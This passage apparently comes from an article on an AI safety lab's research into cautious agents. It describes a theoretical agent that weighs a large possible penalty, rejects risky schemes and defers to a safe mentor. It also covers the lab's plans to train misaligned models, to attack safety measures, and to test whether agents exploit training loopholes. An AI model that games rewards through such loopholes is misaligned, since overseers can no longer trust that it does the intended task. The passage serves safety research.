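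Its other main aim is to test whether the dangers are real. It plans to deliberately train misaligned models, attack proposed safety measures, and look for theoretical predictions that would surprise other researchers if experiments confirmed them. It has promised to publish findings that contradict its expectations. It says that building safer agents seems likely to succeed only if alignment is easy and there is somewhat more time than many expect.

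The lab's members published mostly theoretical work in 2026. One paper, by Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, is about why learners generalise and doesn't test a cautious agent. The lab says it will focus more on experiments from its next round of fellowships. Yegon Kim, who developed AIQI with Juho Lee, is now a research fellow at the lab.

Newer theory in this line of research makes an agent cautious in another way. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a large penalty, −L, possible. Suppose it earns 0.9 points per step, and a new scheme would raise this to 1 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of averaging −1,000 per step. The scheme's expected value is about 0, so the agent rejects it. An agent that already does well has a lot to lose, so it is cautious without a separate rule for choosing the worst model. If its predicted value falls below a fixed threshold, a safe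 mentor takes over.

This agent's average shortfall against its best mentor shrinks to zero, even though no agent can achieve the same against the best policy in every environment. It also has a safety guarantee like the pessimist's. No simple event that a program can detect happens under the agent's control before it has happened under a mentor's.

A useful experiment on language-model agents would start with a loophole that an ordinary agent finds and uses during training. The cautious version would have to do the intended task about as well as the ordinary agent without using the loophole. The researchers would also have to show that the cautious version could find the loophole, because an agent too weak to find it wouldn't use it either.
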